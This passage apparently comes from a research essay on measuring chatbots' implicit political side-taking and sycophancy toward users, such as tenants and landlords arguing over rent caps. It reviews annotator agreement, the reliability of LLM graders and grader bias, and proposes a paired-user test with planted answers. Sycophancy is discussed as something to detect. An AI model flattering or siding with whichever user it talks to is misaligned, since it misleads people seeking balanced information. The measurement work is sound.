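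Annotators seem to agree much less about alignment. *DEBAGREEMENT*, by Pougué-Biyong, Semenova and colleagues, presents 42,894 pairs of comments and replies from political forums on Reddit, where annotators marked whether each reply agreed with the comment, disagreed or was neutral. Scale AI, a data-labelling company whose staff worked on the project, reports that annotators agreed unanimously on only 33 per cent of the pairs. Unanimity is a strict standard, since one dissenter prevents it. Still, Reddit users arguing about Brexit are usually blunter than a chatbot that sympathises with a tenant, so graders may find the chatbot's side-taking harder to detect.

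Graders can agree acceptably on average but poorly on the texts that matter most. For *AlignSurvey* (2025), three social scientists labelled 644 segments of dialogue as positive, neutral or negative. Their agreement met the usual minimum standard, a kappa of 0.60. They disagreed mainly over specialist jargon and sarcastic or ambivalent remarks. A tester could reach the same standard with a set of mostly plain answers and learn little about whether the graders recognise sarcasm.

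Treating 0.60 as a strict pass mark would also be a mistake. Zheng and colleagues point out that researchers often get much lower figures for subjective labels, such as an average kappa of 0.29 in a well-known dataset with 27 categories of emotion. Such labels may still be useful for comparing large groups of answers, but they are a poor basis for telling a developer that one answer took a side.

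Much of stance detection is now done with language models. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) compares more than 40 datasets and sorts the research by learning method, type of data and number of targets. It still defines the task in terms of a single position toward a target, and it lists implicit stance as a critical challenge.

### Whether separate scores are easier to agree on

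Splitting one label into three scores may make grading more reliable, even though it gives graders more opportunities to disagree. *When Annotators Agree but Labels Disagree* (Zhang, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a tweet accepts that climate change is real but says a carbon tax would destroy the economy. One annotator may label it "favor" because of the first part, and another "against" because of the second. They understand the tweet in the same way but disagree about which part should determine the label.

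Zhang had three annotators label 60 texts on each of five targets. They gave each text an overall stance label and separate labels for three narrower subjects. For Joe Biden, the subjects were his electoral momentum, his health and competence, and his policies. The annotators agreed more on the narrower subjects than on overall stance for all five targets. Measured by AC1, agreement rose from 0.87 to an average of 0.95 for Biden and from 0.21 to 0.71 for school closures during the pandemic.

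Graders could disagree in the same way about a reply that tells the tenant "You're right to be fed up" and then gives the balanced summary. If they scored alignment and evaluation separately, they might agree on both.

But Zhang's labels divide one evaluation into several smaller ones, none of which concerns positioning or alignment. Annotators could also mark a subject as not applicable, and the agreement figures exclude those answers. If one annotator thought a tweet criticised Biden's health and another thought it didn't mention his health, that didn't count as a disagreement. Graders of implicit side-taking often disagree about whether a remark takes any position on the cap at all, so a neutrality test has to count "no stance" as an answer when it calculates agreement.

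### Model graders can agree and still be wrong

Companies and researchers mostly use language models as graders because people are slow and expensive. These models often agree closely with one another. For their role-play test, Khetan and Khetan chose three graders with different political leanings: Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agreement among the graders, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.84 to 0.91.

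The graders also scored three control texts, one clearly left-wing, one clearly right-wing and one balanced. On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), the average scores were +50.1, −62.3 and +15.5. The graders placed the balanced text left of centre even though the researchers had chosen graders with different politics. Since there was only one balanced text, it may have leaned slightly left. The graders' high agreement doesn't show whether it did or whether they misjudged it.

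*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against treating reliability statistics as a measure of a grader's skill, because they also depend on which answers the grader scores. It recommends comparing the grader's decisions with known correct ones and reporting how often it wrongly passes or fails an answer. Running the same grader twice with the same instructions measures only the randomness in its output and won't reveal a mistake it makes every time.

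A better check is to change the text and see whether the score changes when it should. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, set two conditions for a valid grader. Its verdict must stay the same after an edit that doesn't affect the quality being graded, and must change after a small edit that does. They also found that simple methods using only the surface form of texts reproduced 55 to 67 per cent of the labels in five public datasets. Two graders might therefore agree because both respond to features such as length or format.

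Chen and colleagues tested how well graders notice overclaiming in a claim's scope or strength. Changing "certain tenants" to "tenants" widens the scope, and changing "might help" to "will help" increases the strength. All seven model graders were more sensitive to the same kind of change, by an average of 0.121. A tester who plants only one kind of hedge could therefore misjudge how well a grader detects hedging in general.

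Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, found both kinds of failure in a related task. They asked four small models to rate their agreement with 239 policy statements from 1 to 7, and then reworded the statements. For example, one statement says that event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate, and a reworded version begins, "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events".

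Rewording meant to preserve the meaning typically moved the answers by 0.3 to 1.2 points, depending on the model and the type of change. Random variation between repeated answers was usually smaller. Models also sometimes failed to change sides when the meaning was reversed. For one type of reversal, the smallest Gemma model failed to do so in 27 per cent of the cases where both its answers were clear.

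Huang and colleagues were measuring the models' own opinions, so their study doesn't give an error rate for graders. It also used models much smaller than the ones companies usually choose for grading. Some of the sensitivity may also be reasonable, because "It is the certificate that organisers should request" suggests a contrast with something else they might request, and the original sentence doesn't. Anyone who borrows this method would need to check with human readers that the harmless edits are in fact harmless.

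### Political lean and general impressions

A grader's politics can affect its scores in ways that are hard to correct. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* compares a model's answers to different users and assumes that any grader bias is about the same for each user. If so, subtracting one score from another removes the bias. But a grader biased towards tenants may score flattery more leniently when the user is a tenant, and subtraction wouldn't remove that difference.

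*Poli-Bias* takes more direct precautions. The grader has to support each score with quotations from both answers. The researchers also hid the countries' names to see whether the grader was reacting to them, but this made little difference. They had a model from another company rescore everything, and two people assessed 50 pairs without seeing the grader's scores and agreed with it reasonably well. Hiding the users' identities would be harder with rent caps, because a grader can tell which user is the tenant from what she says. As Amayuelas and colleagues found with their three graders, using a second grader can also change how many pairs pass, so relying on one is risky.

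Separate scores are also subject to what psychologists call the halo effect. A grader who dislikes an answer's politics may mark it down for certainty and for how it treats the user as well, so that all three scores reflect one general impression. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the main graders judge one criterion at a time to reduce this risk.

Models may be less prone than people to letting a general impression affect their scores for separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how much graders' scores for different qualities of student essays moved together after accounting for the essays' overall quality. On one set of essays, the figure was 0.19 for the median model and 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another, it was 0.37 for the median model and 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters. But the human figures were much lower when the researchers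 calibrated the human scores separately, so the comparison holds only within one analysis. Essay marking is also less likely than politics to provoke a strong general impression.

### A proposed test of the three acts

The following proposed test combines these precautions. It would first measure whether graders can reliably detect implicit side-taking, then measure it in chatbots.

1. Pair the users. For each contested question, the tester writes opening messages for a supporter and an opponent, such as the tenant and her landlord. The messages should match in length, anger and number of factual mistakes.
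2. Pair the requests. In separate conversations, each user asks for a plain answer, the case for the policy and the case against it. With 40 questions, this makes 40 × 2 × 3 = 240 conversations for each chatbot.
3. Show graders the whole conversation, with the chatbot's name removed. Joseph, Friedland and colleagues (2017), in *ConStance*, showed that the amount of context annotators receive can affect how they label political tweets.
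4. Use separate scales and separate graders. One group scores evaluation, from −2 (against the policy) to +2 (for it). Another scores how firmly the answer commits to each side's claims, from 0 to 4, and the tester compares claims with equally strong evidence, as with the hedge gap. A third group scores alignment, from −2 (against this user) to +2 (with this user), from which the tester can calculate sycophancy.
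5. Recruit graders from both sides of each question, in equal numbers. Model graders can score the same conversations, so that the tester can compare them with people.
6. Mix in planted answers. The tester starts with a balanced answer and makes versions that differ in one hedge, one question or one sarcastic remark, along with a reworded version that keeps the meaning. Each planted answer appears after the supporter's message for some graders and after the opponent's for others.

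The tester knows what changed in each planted answer, so they can check the graders against those changes as well as against one another. The table shows how the scores should move if the three acts are distinct. The starting point is the balanced summary about rent caps.

| Change | Evaluation of the cap | Positioning | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lets tenants stay" becomes "might let tenants stay" | Little change | Less firm for the cap | Little change |
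| Adds "Would you like help writing to your councillor in support of a cap?" | Little change | Little change | Toward the tenant, away from the landlord |
| Adds "Nothing gets new flats built like telling builders what they may charge." | Against the cap | Little change | Away from the tenant, toward the landlord |
| "Owners sell up" becomes "owners put their flats up for sale" | No change | No change | No change |

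The tester should also plant the reverse of each cue, with the hedge on the opponents' claim, an offer to help write against the cap, and a joke at the landlords' expense. Otherwise, graders who always notice slights against tenants but never those against landlords would look more perceptive than they are. No grader should see two versions of the same answer, because the difference would be obvious.

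The harmless versions are needed to interpret the others. If graders report less commitment to the cap in 60 of 100 answers with an added hedge, but also in 50 of 100 harmless rewordings, the hedge accounts for only about 10 of the 60. A test of real chatbots should not use a scale on which graders do this badly.

Low overall agreement can come from a real difference between groups of graders rather than from carelessness. Landlords may agree that the sarcastic remark is a mild joke, while tenants agree that it is an insult. The tester should therefore calculate kappa within each group as well as across all graders. If agreement is high within each group and low between them, the groups read the remark differently. Averaging their scores would hide this, so the tester should report each group's scores separately.

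The tester also has to separate differences between chatbots from differences between graders. *Skewed Score*, a UK AI Security Institute paper, proposes a statistical model that estimates both at once, including whether human and AI graders score differently. In this test, the model could include each grader's side and whether it matches the user's, which would show whether graders are more lenient toward answers that flatter users on their own side.

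### What would show that one score is enough

To find out whether the three scores are worth the extra work, the tester needs to compare them with a single overall score. Another group of graders reads the same conversations and scores each answer from −2 (sides against the policy) to +2 (sides with it). If four graders score each of the three acts, a fair comparison needs twelve to give the overall score, because an average of twelve judgements varies less than an average of four.

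It is tempting to look at how closely the three scores correlate, but correlations are easy to misread here. Unreliable scores correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing. The usual correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

If positioning and alignment correlate at 0.6 and have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.6 / √0.42, or about 0.93, so the two scores may be nearly the same even though the raw correlation makes them look fairly distinct. A high correlation doesn't necessarily mean that graders can't separate the two, however. If a chatbot is hesitant and unfriendly with the same users, the scores would correlate highly even if graders could easily tell hesitancy from unfriendliness.

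Testing what the scores can predict is more informative. The tester uses half of the questions to build two predictors, one from the overall score and one from the three separate scores. Each is meant to predict which change a planted answer contains and how much new readers on each side approve of real answers. The tester then checks both predictors on the other half of the questions.

Both sets of predictions should include which side the user is on, because leaving it out would give alignment an unfair advantage. A reply that favours the cap usually sides with the tenant and against the landlord, so anyone who knows the user's side can work out much of the alignment from the overall score. Alignment adds information only when it differs from what the score and the user's side would suggest, as when a chatbot gives the balanced summary and then offers to help only the tenant write to her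 councillor.

The three scores add nothing if they predict neither the planted changes nor readers' approval better than the overall score does. The tester should decide in advance on the smallest improvement worth having and collect enough answers to rule it out, because a small study could miss a real advantage. If the three scores identify the planted changes better but don't predict approval better, graders can tell the acts apart, but the difference doesn't affect whether readers approve. A developer might still want the separate scores to see what to fix.

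The result could also differ for each act. Graders might easily recognise alignment but miss most single hedges. In that case, the tester should keep the alignment score, drop the graders' score for positioning, and measure hedging by counting hedges and checking the evidence for each claim.
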